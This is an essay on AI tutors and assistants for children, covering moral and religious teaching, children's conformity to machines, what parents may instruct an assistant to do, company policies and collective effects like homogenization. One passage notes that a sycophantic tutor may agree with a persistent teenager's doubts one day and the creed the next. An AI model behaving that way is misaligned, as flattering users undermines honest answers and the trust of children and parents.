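A catechism teaches almost entirely by testimony, and many believers understood its answers only years after learning them. They could understand them later because they grew up among people who lived by those answers. Without such people, a child may learn the words without coming to understand them.

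The insincere tutor could probably teach the girl to help the poor as long as he hid his opinion, so passing on a rule doesn't require sincerity. But if she learned the truth at sixteen, she could reasonably feel cheated and start to doubt other things he had taught her. An AI tutor doesn't deceive her in this way if she knows what it is, but it can't be an example of an adult who has lived by a belief and found it worthwhile.

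These cases weaken the claim that software can't teach any morality. They support the narrower conclusion that it shouldn't be the main source of a child's moral education, because even a storybook works best when people provide the rest of that education.

### Socratic assistants and moral advisors

Several philosophers have proposed giving AI a limited part in moral thinking, though they had adults in mind. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. The advisor would collect the facts and recommend the choice that best fits the user's own values. Experts could build in basic limits, such as never recommending theft, and prepare versions for particular outlooks. A person who wants to be a good Catholic but isn't sure what that requires could choose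 one set up by a Catholic expert.

In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the user chooses the values and receives the advice. Case D is similar, but the parents choose the values, and the child receives the advice without seeing the instructions. A sixteen-year-old believer who picks a Catholic advisor for herself is much closer to the proposal.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think that even adults would learn too little from an AI advisor that does the moral reasoning for them. Users who lost access to it might judge no better than before, and it gives them little reason to question the values they started with. Lara and Deckers object even more strongly to letting machines make moral decisions outright. A machine programmed with the common opinions of the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views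 on slavery. People who stopped making moral decisions would also lose practice at making them.

Their alternative is a program that has no fixed moral theory and asks questions, as Socrates did. The user always gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the program checks facts, points out contradictions and vague words, and asks things like "What makes you think that?" It could also warn the user that a view is unusual, without claiming that this makes it wrong. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds that AI could do better than human moral instruction only if it helped people decide for themselves.

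A Socratic assistant might suit a fourteen-year-old who enjoys arguing, but it suits small children less well because it needs a user who already has opinions to examine. It may also be tiresome, as the British trial of LearnLM in maths showed. Lara and Deckers also want sensors to track the user's sleep, hormones and surroundings, so that the program can warn the user against making decisions when tired. This would be worse for a child than for an adult, and few parents should agree to it.

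Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant wouldn't directly change what people want, but they hope that good arguments would have some effect, partly because people might trust a machine more than another person. That hope is less attractive for children, since a child who trusts the machine more than her mother may stop checking what it tells her.

An AI tutor's more practical advantages are patience and breadth. It can explain for the tenth time why it was unfair to change the rules halfway through a game. It can also describe what Buddhists, Muslims and atheists think about eating animals, which most parents would struggle to do. But presenting a range of views can mislead children when a question has a settled answer. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand objects to teaching every moral question as if it were open, because the case against cheating isn't a matter of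 opinion. He compares it to a mathematical proof, which pupils gain from working out even though the answer is settled. An AI tutor could lead a child towards the reasons against cheating and still let her make up her own mind about eating meat.

### Evidence on children and machines

Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested whether children and adults conform to robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). They used the psychologist Solomon Asch's task, in which people match lines by length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Sixty adults conformed to human peers but not to three small humanoid robots. Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 answered 87% of questions correctly when alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students' resistance to a robot's wrong answer in maths, describes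 the same age difference across several experiments.

Children also give in to other children. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment in which 85% of children aged 3 to 5, and 42% of those aged 6 to 8, deferred to three classmates on the same kind of task. Some of this is only politeness, since four-year-olds conformed less when they could point in private, and children who had gone along with adults about which line was longest relied on their own judgment when they had to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. But the paper's own finding suggests that the influence can last at least a day.

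Results with robots are also less consistent than Vollmer's study alone suggests. According to *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, one research group found no conformity to robots at all. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played an imitation game at school with a robot called Nao, and they reported copying its odd movements more often than the video showed they had. They may have given the answer they thought the adults wanted, so children's own reports aren't a reliable measure of a robot's influence.

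Small children don't believe machines blindly, but they can come to trust one that is usually right. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant* (2024), Li and Yow had 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watch a robot or a person name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then decide whether to accept the same informant's names for new objects. The children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate people, but the younger ones trusted inaccurate people more than inaccurate robots.

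These experiments concern lines, movements and names, while the evidence on moral judgement comes mostly from adults. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, adults judged other people's moral character under group pressure. When the group consisted of avatars in virtual reality, they changed their earlier judgement about 28% of the time, and it made no clear difference whether they thought people or AI controlled the avatars. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 American adults a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, with advice for or against. The participants' judgements tended to follow the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, although 80% said they would have judged the same without it.

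Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that 900 Americans rated moral advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. As Sparrow could point out, sounding wise isn't the same as being wise. But many people may trust a machine's moral advice as readily as Adam does in Sparrow's example, which makes it more important whose instructions the machine follows.

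Mei and colleagues found that parents and children aged 3 to 6 talked about feelings for about 15 minutes when the researchers' assistant coached the parent, and for 9 minutes when the parent used an ordinary chatbot. With the coaching assistant, children said 370 words on average instead of 165, and 19 emotion words instead of 10, though the share of emotion words fell slightly, from about 6% to 5%. The researchers don't claim that parents became better at guiding emotions. Of the 16 children, 13 drew the assistant as a friendly character, although its job was to help their parents.

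None of these studies followed a child's moral beliefs over months of using an AI tutor. They show that machines can influence children and that adults underestimate such influence on themselves, but not how long a belief learned this way would last.

### Passing on a faith and indoctrinating a child

Hand and White define indoctrination differently. White thinks the indoctrinator must intend to stop the learner from reflecting on a belief. Hand defines indoctrination by its result, which is that someone holds beliefs that don't depend on evidence and argument and so are hard to correct with new evidence. A tutor program has no intentions of its own in White's sense, but the parents in case D do. If they told it to avoid rival views so that their child wouldn't consider them, they are indoctrinating the child by White's definition. By Hand's definition, they may be doing so even if they only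 wanted to keep the lessons short.

Hand's definition also risks classing ordinary religious upbringing as indoctrination, because religious creeds are contentious. He argues that nobody can reliably persuade others of a contentious belief by reason alone, so teaching it as known truth involves some kind of manipulation or pressure. But a five-year-old whose parents say grace will believe in God because they do, and it seems harsh to call this indoctrination before anyone knows how her parents will answer her questions when she is ten.

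It makes more sense to judge religious upbringing over time. Parents pass on a faith when they pray with a child, tell her what they believe and why, and let her find out that decent people believe otherwise. They indoctrinate her if they keep her from weighing the belief as she grows up. Children raised in these two ways may end up equally devout, but the one who was free to weigh the belief could explain why she kept it.

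Clayton and Stevens criticise Hand from the other side, arguing that his ban on indoctrination is in tension with his justification for basic rules. If rules exist to keep the peace, they might do so better when people obey them without ever asking why. The best answer is probably that a child's claim to think for herself doesn't come from the need for peace, so it can limit how adults keep the peace.

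In *Family Values*, Brighouse and Swift draw a similar line for parents. They accept that parents may share their beliefs as part of a close relationship with a child, but they don't think parents have a right to shape a child's values just because the values are their own. They also want children to grow up able to judge those values. A mother who takes her daughter to church is sharing part of her life. If she has a tutor teach her daughter the same doctrine in another room, the two of them share nothing, so her strongest reason for passing on her faith doesn't apply.

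The creed tutor also teaches several kinds of lesson. Parents can delegate the lesson that cheating is wrong, with the reasons why, much as they delegate arithmetic. If the creed forbids meat, Hand would have the tutor explain the arguments on both sides. If it bans homosexual acts, a rule he considers unjustified, he would want the tutor to teach against the ban. Parents who believe in the ban won't accept his classification, and their disagreement is a reason for the child to hear more than one view.

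### A tutor that never tires or doubts

Unlike a catechism, which is a short book that can't respond to a child, an AI tutor can answer every objection she thinks of, in words chosen for her, as often as she likes. This difference weakens the argument parents could make that a catechism contains no doubt either, and that generations of children have survived it. The amount of teaching also matters. An hour of religious lessons a week for 40 weeks a year comes to 40 hours, while three hours with a creed tutor on each of 180 school days comes to 540.

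The tutor's skill at arithmetic adds to its influence. Li and Yow found that small children trust a machine that has been right before, and this tutor has answered questions about fractions correctly for years. It states the creed as confidently as the seven times table. A human teacher might hesitate over a question about suffering, and the child would learn from the pause that the question is harder than multiplication.

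Children also learn from adults' doubts. A girl who hears her father admit that he doesn't know why God lets children die, and who sees him go to church the next morning, learns how a person can keep a belief without having every answer. An AI tutor could admit the same thing if its instructions allowed it, but nothing it did the next day would show her how hard it is to live with that doubt.

In practice, language models don't hold a position as reliably as the parents might hope. Because of sycophancy, a determined teenager may get the tutor to agree with her doubts one day and with the creed again the next. She could conclude that whoever argues longest settles a moral question, which neither her parents nor their critics would want.

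The tutor's tirelessness matters more to the verdict on case D than its being a machine. An hour a week with the same tutor, in a home where relatives argue at dinner and the child uses a library, would be little worse than a catechism. Several hours a day for ten years, with rival views left out, would be worse than almost anything a human teacher could do, because human teachers get tired and stop. The parents of a six-year-old could keep the tutor for arithmetic and answer her questions about God themselves. By sixteen, she should also be able to ask people who will answer differently.

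## What an assistant set up by a parent owes the child

The tutor in case D teaches the creed because the parents told it to, and it would teach a different creed for another family in the same way. If its teaching wrongs the child, that is because it follows instructions well. Software can't have obligations, so "what the assistant owes the child" means what the people who build it and set it up must make it do.

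### How intent alignment leaves the child out

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known definition of intent alignment, which mentions only the AI system and the person whose wishes it tries to carry out. Suppose a mother instructs a tutor to tell her son that his absent father never asks about him, although the father writes every week. A tutor that repeats this convincingly satisfies the definition. Because the definition doesn't mention the son, harm to him can't make the tutor less aligned. Christiano meant the definition to be narrow, not to cover everything a good system should do.

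Most parents want their children to do well, so one might expect an assistant that understood its parent to protect the child too. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to understand what people value rather than obey them to the letter. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, for example, the model can prompt a user to reconsider sending an angry email they might later regret.

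That would help the son if his mother wrote the instruction in a rage, but not if she had thought about it for a year and still wanted it. A tutor that ignored her because she must "really" want something kinder would be replacing her judgement with its own guess, which the same passage warns against. The son needs protection that doesn't depend on his mother's wishes, however well the tutor understands them.

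Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a wider account in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They described a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and called an assistant misaligned if it favours one of them too much in a way that harms another, such as its developer over the user or its user over society. By this account, the lying tutor is misaligned, but the son has no fixed role. He types the questions, so he is a user, while his mother wrote the instructions, much as a developer would. If she instead used an assistant to write him a cruel letter, he would be only a member of society.

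The parent, the child, the company and the state all have claims on the assistant. The parent's claim is the broadest, because she is responsible for the child and knows him, and it should settle nearly all ordinary questions, from the order of his lessons to whether the tutor tells jokes. The child has claims to safety, to some privacy and to a growing say in his own life, and the parent can't waive those that exist partly to protect him from her. The company can refuse to build something it thinks wrong, but its wish to keep customers gives it no claim over the child. The state can set minimum standards for everyone.

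### What developers let a parent change

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI ranks instructions by source in this order: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root-level rules come from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Developers are the businesses and individuals who build products on the models, and users are the people who type. thezvi finds this order essentially unchanged in the October version.

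How much control a parent has over an AI tutor depends on a technical choice she may not know she is making. If a mother writes instructions into the settings of an ordinary account that her son then uses, the model cannot reliably distinguish her messages from his. thezvi explains that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority, so a user who has banned herself from ordering sweets can lift the ban by saying so. The son could apparently cancel his mother's rules in the same way. If she instead builds the tutor as a developer, her instructions outrank his.

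OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out the rules it has added for users aged 13 to 17. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, avoid both talking down to teenagers and treating them as adults, and be clear about what to expect. They should take extra care when a teenager asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. Since August 2026 OpenAI has automatically placed users it believes to be under 18 in a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reports that this version must not suggest it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parental controls apply only if both the parent and the teenager agree, but OpenAI says the built-in protections apply even without those controls.

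The Model Spec gives adults some control over the model's viewpoint. Infobae reports that users and developers can openly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one on the assumption that the person would like it. In OpenAI's example, someone who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get an even-handed account of a Supreme Court ruling. Likewise, a tutor shouldn't slant its history lessons just because a family goes to church. In case D the parents openly asked for a perspective, but the request didn't come from the child.

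The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says more than OpenAI's published principles about what an operator, meaning a business or person who builds a product on Claude, may do to that product's users. An operator can give Claude a persona, confine it to certain tasks or have it decline certain subjects, but can't turn it against the users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic limits its own app to adults, but it expects Claude to encounter minors through other companies' products and wants it to adjust its answers when there are real signs of a user's age.

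The constitution also covers people who are neither operators nor users. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. The mother who wants a cruel letter is like the client, and her son is like the people the codes protect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar but vaguer principle in OpenAI's document, that models should consider the circumstances of the people their work affects.

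Google relies more on controlling who can use which products. In 2025 it began opening its Gemini app to children under 13 through accounts that parents supervise with its Family Link service, and parents can switch access off. Its terms that year barred outside developers from using Gemini's programming interface in apps directed at under-18s. Developers could loosen filters for categories such as harassment, but could not turn off those that block content endangering children.

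| Company | A parent can | A developer can | Fixed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set quiet hours, turn off features and reduce sensitive content for a linked teenager | Set the task, tone and stated viewpoint | Root-level rules |
| Anthropic | Nothing for a child in its own app, which is for adults | Set the persona and task, and rule out subjects | No denial of being an AI, and safety information when a life is at risk |
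| Google | Allow or block the app for a young child | Loosen some filters, but not build for under-18s | Filters against content that endangers children |

These rules describe what the companies intend. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. The product refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised, but some other protections got worse after the launch, and the institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. A parent who has read the rules therefore still doesn't know how the product will behave.

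### People who serve a child while an adult pays

Adults have long paid people to serve children, and several professions have worked out what a child can expect when the child's interests conflict with the adult's wishes.

A private tutor's job is the most similar to an AI tutor's, but it gives the child the least protection. The parents choose the syllabus and can dismiss her. In some American states any adult who suspects child abuse must report it, so a tutor there has at least one duty the parents can't cancel. Otherwise the child depends on the tutor's decency. If the parents ask her to lie to the child about his father, she can refuse and resign. An AI tutor can't resign, so somebody has to decide in advance which instructions it won't follow.

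In a paediatrician's office, the parents make most decisions and pay the bill, but the child is the patient. The American Academy of Pediatrics holds that doctors have responsibilities to the patient that don't depend on what the parents want. Doctors seek the child's agreement when she is old enough to give it, and often see teenagers alone for part of a visit. Every American state lets minors consent to care for sexually transmitted infections without a parent, though some set a minimum age. Legislators accepted this partly because teenagers who expected the clinic to tell their parents would stay away.

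In a trust, one person sets the terms and another carries them out, much as when a parent writes instructions for a tutor. A grandfather has wide control over those terms and can, for example, direct that his granddaughter receive the money only for university. But under the Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, he can't free the trustee from the duty to act in good faith and for the benefit of the people the trust is meant to serve.

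Lawyers have the most detailed rules. Under Rule 1.14 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer should keep up a normal client relationship with a minor as far as reasonably possible, which includes taking the child's instructions and keeping her confidences. If she is at risk of substantial harm and can't protect herself, the lawyer may act to protect her but may reveal only what that requires. According to the official comment, even children of five or six can have opinions that deserve weight in a custody case. Another rule lets someone else pay the lawyer only if this doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement or the client's confidentiality.

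A guardian ad litem, whom a court appoints to look after a child's interests in a case, recommends what she thinks is best for the child, even if the child wants something else. It would be dangerous for an assistant to act on its own view of a child's best interests in this way, even if the child is only four. The guardian can visit the home and talk to teachers, and a judge hears her recommendation and can reject it. The assistant would know only what people typed, and nobody would review its decision before it took effect.

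In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, the Oxford computer scientist Jun Zhao describes two ways designers can misjudge a child. They can overprotect her by assuming she can't decide anything, or overlook her vulnerability by assuming she can decide everything. The lawyer's rule avoids both by starting with the child's wishes and departing from them only to prevent serious harm. An assistant can't judge a child's capacity as a lawyer can, so it needs duties that call for less judgement.

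### Five duties

The professional rules have enough in common to support a short list:

1. Don't deceive the child in ways that harm her.
2. Tell her, in words she can understand, that it is an AI.
3. If she is in serious danger, help her reach someone who can act.
4. Don't keep her from other people or other sources of help.
5. Give her own wishes more weight as she grows older.

The duty against harmful deception follows from the trustee's good faith, and it allows some pretending. Few people would think a babysitter wronged a four-year-old by playing along when she asked whether Father Christmas is real. Anthropic's constitution is stricter and rules out even white lies, so a toy built on Claude would have to say something like "What do you think?" The duty against harmful deception is enough to protect the child, though a company may prefer a rule that doesn't require software to judge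 which lies are harmless.

An assistant's duty to say that it is an AI has to fit the child's age. A fourteen-year-old needs a plain answer when she asks, but not regular reminders. The girl in case A may never ask, because she may assume that every voice belongs to a person or an animal. Her parents will probably have to explain that the toy is an AI, and the toy shouldn't contradict them by claiming to miss her.

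The software could help a child by connecting her to a crisis line or, as *Designing for children's autonomy and agency* proposes, by giving her a way to seek help that she can see, choose and adjust. It doesn't have to investigate, or always tell the parent, who may be the danger. Its duty not to keep her from other people supports this, because a child who can reach a teacher or a grandmother doesn't depend on the software's judgement.

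Giving a child's wishes more weight as she gets older mostly reduces how much her parents can decide without her. The parents of the nine-year-old in case B can choose his tutor's subjects and tone. If he were sixteen, the tutor could let him change the tone and choose when to study, while his parents still decided how much tutoring to pay for. The software does not need to judge his maturity, because the company can base the settings on his age.

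### Four conflicts

**Denying a scientific fact.** Suppose the parents in case D instruct the tutor to teach their ten-year-old that the Earth is about 6,000 years old. Geologists have dated it to roughly 4.5 billion years by measuring how far radioactive elements in ancient rocks and meteorites have decayed. The parents sincerely believe the smaller figure, so they aren't asking the tutor to lie in the way the mother was. But the child trusts the tutor because it is right about fractions, so he will take its answer as fact.

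The tutor can honestly tell him what his church teaches and why its members believe it. Anthropic's constitution treats this as honest because explaining a religious teaching doesn't endorse it. The parents may also leave the subject out at his age, as many schools leave out subjects, and he would lose little. But the tutor shouldn't give 6,000 years as its own answer. If he asks what geologists think, it should tell him or admit that his parents have asked it not to discuss the question. The admission matters because he can then ask someone else, whereas the hidden instructions in case D give him no reason to.

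The tutor should answer more firmly when a false belief could injure the child. Telling a fifteen-year-old that condoms don't prevent infection would endanger her, and not answering when she asks could too. Her parents may reasonably want to discuss sex with her themselves, so the tutor could give a short, correct answer and suggest that she talk to them or a doctor.

**Reporting a secret.** Suppose the mother in case C sets up a new assistant and tells it to report to her anything her daughter asks it to keep private. The girl writes that she likes another girl in her class and that her swimming coach has asked her for photographs. By the lawyer's rule, the assistant should pass on only the message about the coach, and only to someone who can protect her. Before doing so, it should tell the girl and offer her the chance to tell her mother herself. If the coach is also her mother's boyfriend,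 the assistant should direct the girl to a school counsellor or a crisis line.

An example in OpenAI's October document, described by thezvi, supports asking first. A user whose earlier emails mention a peanut allergy asks the model to order pad thai. The model should ask whether to tell the restaurant about the allergy rather than share it unasked. A first crush matters more to a fourteen-year-old girl than an allergy does to an adult, so the reason for asking is even stronger in her case.

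The mother may fairly reply that she, not a company, is responsible for deciding what is dangerous. She can keep much of that control by telling the girl, before she confides anything, what her mother will hear. The assistant also mustn't promise secrecy, since the company's reviewers may read the conversation. Some messages are less clear-cut than those about the crush or the coach, such as an admission that she got drunk once at a party. For these, encouraging her to talk to an adult is probably better than reporting her, because a mistaken report can make her unwilling to ask for help again.

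**Discouraging a friendship.** A father dislikes his thirteen-year-old daughter's friend Maya and tells the assistant to discourage the friendship without mentioning him. He is entitled to disapprove, to say so and, within limits, to forbid visits. But he wants the assistant to do it because his daughter would discount his advice and may trust advice from a source that seems to have no stake in the matter. That makes the instruction manipulative even if everything the assistant says about Maya is true.

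Parents do sometimes ask an aunt to have a quiet word with a child. But the girl knows that her aunt and father talk, and the aunt may have met Maya and can tell the father that he is wrong. An assistant has only the father's description of Maya. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company added a relevant root-level section to its rules in October 2025. The section, called "Respect real-world ties", discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them rely emotionally on the assistant. Because it is root-level, it should hold even if a parent has developer access.

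A difficult friend also gives a girl practice in tolerating discomfort, which Neugnot-Cerioli counts as part of a teenager's wellbeing. That doesn't justify protecting the friendship if the friend is a twenty-five-year-old man she met online. The assistant should then ask about him, explain why adults who want secrets from children are dangerous, and encourage her to tell someone, without needing instruction from her father. In Maya's case, it could offer to help her father work out what to say to her.

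**Hiding that it reports to the parent.** A mother receives a weekly summary of her son's conversations with an assistant and instructs it to say no if he asks whether she can see them. *Case Study* (Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues, 2020) applies philosophical rules about consent to language software, using an interpreter as one example. The client trusts the interpreter to translate faithfully, so the interpreter should tell her before doing otherwise. The son likewise assumes that he is writing only to the assistant, and the mother's instruction is meant to keep him believing it.

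*Case Study* also uses a test from Immanuel Kant, under which an action is wrong if the reasons for it would make no sense in a world where everyone with those reasons did the same. The mother wants the denial so that her son will keep confiding. If every parent gave the same instruction, no child would believe the denial, so it would no longer work. The assistant's maker can't reply, as some parents might, that the denial doesn't need to work for every child, because the maker's rule applies to all of them and teenagers talk to each other.

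The assistant should never deny that it reports to the parents. Ideally, it should tell the child without being asked, as SB 1119 will require for alerts to parents with linked accounts. A standing notice that adults may be able to read the conversation also means the assistant needn't lie in the rare emergency when parents have to read it without telling the child first. A nine-year-old should get the same notice in simpler words.

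### The risk of companies overriding families

All of these verdicts limit what a parent can make her own assistant do. A handful of companies supply most of the models, so their employees would be setting those limits for millions of families who never elected them. They might start by correcting a family's beliefs about the age of the Earth and later treat its views on abortion or gender as errors too. The Supreme Court held in *Pierce* that a state may not "standardize" children, and it would be odd to let a private company do it, particularly since parents have no constitutional rights against companies.

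The companies' own words give the objection some support. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that control of AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few, yet OpenAI alone writes the root-level rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company with that goal may refuse an instruction that would not harm the child, because a newspaper would mock it.

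The objection defeats the idea that an assistant should decide what is best for a child and quietly work towards it, but it does much less to weaken the five duties. They set only a narrow minimum, and four of them concern how the assistant treats the child rather than what it teaches her. A Catholic family and an atheist family can both want a tutor that won't lie to their daughter about who reads her messages. The duty against harmful deception does affect lessons when it stops the tutor from giving 6,000 years as its own answer for the age of the Earth. The parents can still have the tutor explain their belief at length and leave out geology, and they can teach the rest themselves.

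Companies should also be open with parents. A company can publish its fixed rules before anyone buys the product and tell a parent at once when its tutor won't follow an instruction. If the tutor accepted the instruction about the Earth and then ignored it, it would be deceiving the parents. If it refuses openly, they can choose another tutor or a book. The main exception is when a child reports that a parent is hurting her, because telling that parent would defeat the purpose of the report. Being able to switch protects families less when all the large companies have similar rules. It also leaves some children without minimum protections, because a parent with some technical skill can run a freely available model at home without any company's rules.

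Another reply is that public law should set the minimum an assistant owes the child. Legislators answer to voters, courts can strike down a bad rule, and the same rule binds every company. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. This would give a child some protection without requiring software to have a theory of upbringing. OpenAI has itself asked for public standards. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposes an international institute for youth AI safety and says that responsibility shouldn't fall mainly on parents. The proposal would also spread the blame if a product failed.

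A legislature could write one party's opinions into the legal minimum and override more families than any company has. In the United States, a law that dictated what a tutor says about geology would also face a First Amendment challenge. Laws on conduct are easier to defend, such as a ban on denying that a parent receives reports or a duty to offer a crisis line. Companies and parents would then still decide what a tutor says about the age of the Earth. Each company should publish its rule so that parents can read it before they sign up.

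## How one family's choice affects other children

An AI system that treats one child well could still affect other children. If most of a ten-year-old's friends go home to talk to chatbots, she has fewer people to play with, even if she doesn't use one herself. Her parents can't prevent this, however careful they are. The best-interests standard and the right to an open future give them little help, because both apply to one family's decision at a time, while friendships and school standards depend on what many families decide.

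### Competition for places

Suppose 400 children apply to a selective school, which gives its 100 places to those with the highest test scores. One girl's parents buy her an AI tutor, she gains ten points, and she takes the last place from a boy who knows as much as he did before. The next year, all 400 applicants' parents buy the tutor. If each child gains ten points, the school admits the same 100 children it would have admitted if nobody had bought the tutor, even though all 400 families have paid for it.

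Economists call a good positional when its value to one person depends on how much of it other people have. Education is only partly positional. Learning more maths will help a child understand a mortgage later, no matter what their neighbours know. But where schools and employers rank people for a limited number of places, a child who gains a place takes it from another.

A child whose parents refuse AI may therefore learn as much as he would have in 2020 and still drop from the top of the class to the middle. If most of his classmates hand in polished homework, his teacher may also set harder work, which he has to do alone. So his mother may reasonably buy an AI tutor she thinks unnecessary, which adds to the pressure on parents who still refuse AI.

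### A classroom example

Companion chatbots can create similar pressure without any competition for places. In a hypothetical class of 21 children, all the parents wish that no child had one. They think a chatbot leaves a child worse off by the equivalent of $19 a month, after weighing the child's enjoyment against the subscription, lost sleep and the parents' worry. But a child without one also loses the equivalent of $2 a month for each classmate who has one, because that classmate is less free to play and talks about characters the child doesn't know.

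| Classmates with a chatbot | Loss without one | Loss with one | What her parents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $19 | Refuse |
| 9 | $18 | $19 | Refuse |
| 10 | $20 | $19 | Buy |
| 20 | $40 | $19 | Buy |

Now the company gives ten of the children a free trial. The other parents would lose $20 by holding out and $19 by buying, so they buy. When the trial ends, the first ten families start paying, because a child who was the only one to give up her chatbot would lose $40. Every family ends up $19 a month worse off than if the chatbot had never arrived, although no parent made a mistake.

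Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this kind of situation a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew the researchers might really make the offer. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give it up alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. But the average TikTok user would pay $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, give up the app together.

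The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports why people kept using apps they wished didn't exist. Of these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Almost nobody wished a maps app, included for comparison, didn't exist. The size of the trap depends on how it is measured. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off without the app on campus, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

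This finding may not apply to children's use of chatbots. The students were all at least 18, and Bursztyn and colleagues say that children's preferences may differ in important ways. Social media connects its users to each other, whereas a companion chatbot talks to each child separately. A child without one may miss some jokes at lunch but will still get party invitations. The students were judging for themselves, while parents have to guess what their child is missing. Only 8% of the Australian children in eSafety's survey had ever used a companion, so in few classes would anywhere near half the children use one. A trap is more likely with homework help, because far more children use it and their marks depend partly on how others do.

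### Whether shared models make people more alike

Parents who each choose the best tutor they can find may end up choosing the same few models. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) explain in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* why this could narrow a generation's ideas. A model that learns to predict the next word favours common phrases and views, and training on people's ratings can narrow its style further. People who write with it pick up its habits, and their writing then becomes training data for later models. Having several companies to choose from may not help much, because AI-assisted writing converges even when people use different companies' models, according to research summarised in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

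The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is strongest for tasks that involve inventing something. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters judged people's ideas more creative when they used ChatGPT to come up with them. But when the task was to design a toy, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it. The review also describes 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves. A meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* found the same general pattern across experiments that compared people working with AI and people working alone.

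Few studies involve school pupils. *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.'s Effects on Creativity* describes work by Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, whose team compared application essays from before and after ChatGPT appeared. The later essays used more colourful language but lacked truly creative ideas, though human judges rated them as more creative. The comparison can't show which applicants used ChatGPT or rule out the effect of changes in what colleges asked for.

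Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had one model rewrite 1,375 student essays and another score them. On a five-point scale for how well paragraphs connected, the top third of the original essays scored 1.4 points higher than the bottom third. When the model was simply asked to improve the essays, the difference fell to 0.05. The weaker essays had caught up, which most teachers would welcome, but the essays with the most original structure also became more conventional. When the instructions asked for stronger arguments and counterarguments, the essays varied more in the depth of their reasoning than the originals had. The students never used the AI themselves, so the study doesn't show how using it would affect them.

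The closest evidence on younger children is about the quality of their stories, not the variety. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, compared stories that 38 children aged 7 to 12 made with a paper storyboard and with software that suggested keywords and drew pictures. The gap in scores between the stronger and weaker halves fell from 1.03 points with paper to 0.17 with the software. Some of that drop is probably chance, because children who do unusually well on one task tend to do less well on the next. But the software may also have limited the best storyteller, who asked, "Can I type my own keywords?!" Her score dropped from 4.65 to 3.30.

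Much seems to depend on how the software helps. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked them questions instead of making suggestions. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports that stories from mixed networks of people and AI were eventually more varied than stories from people alone, while stories from AI alone became less varied over time. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no increase in similarity when writers got ideas from AI models with different personas, but it included only 97 stories, a third as many as the experiment it was checking.

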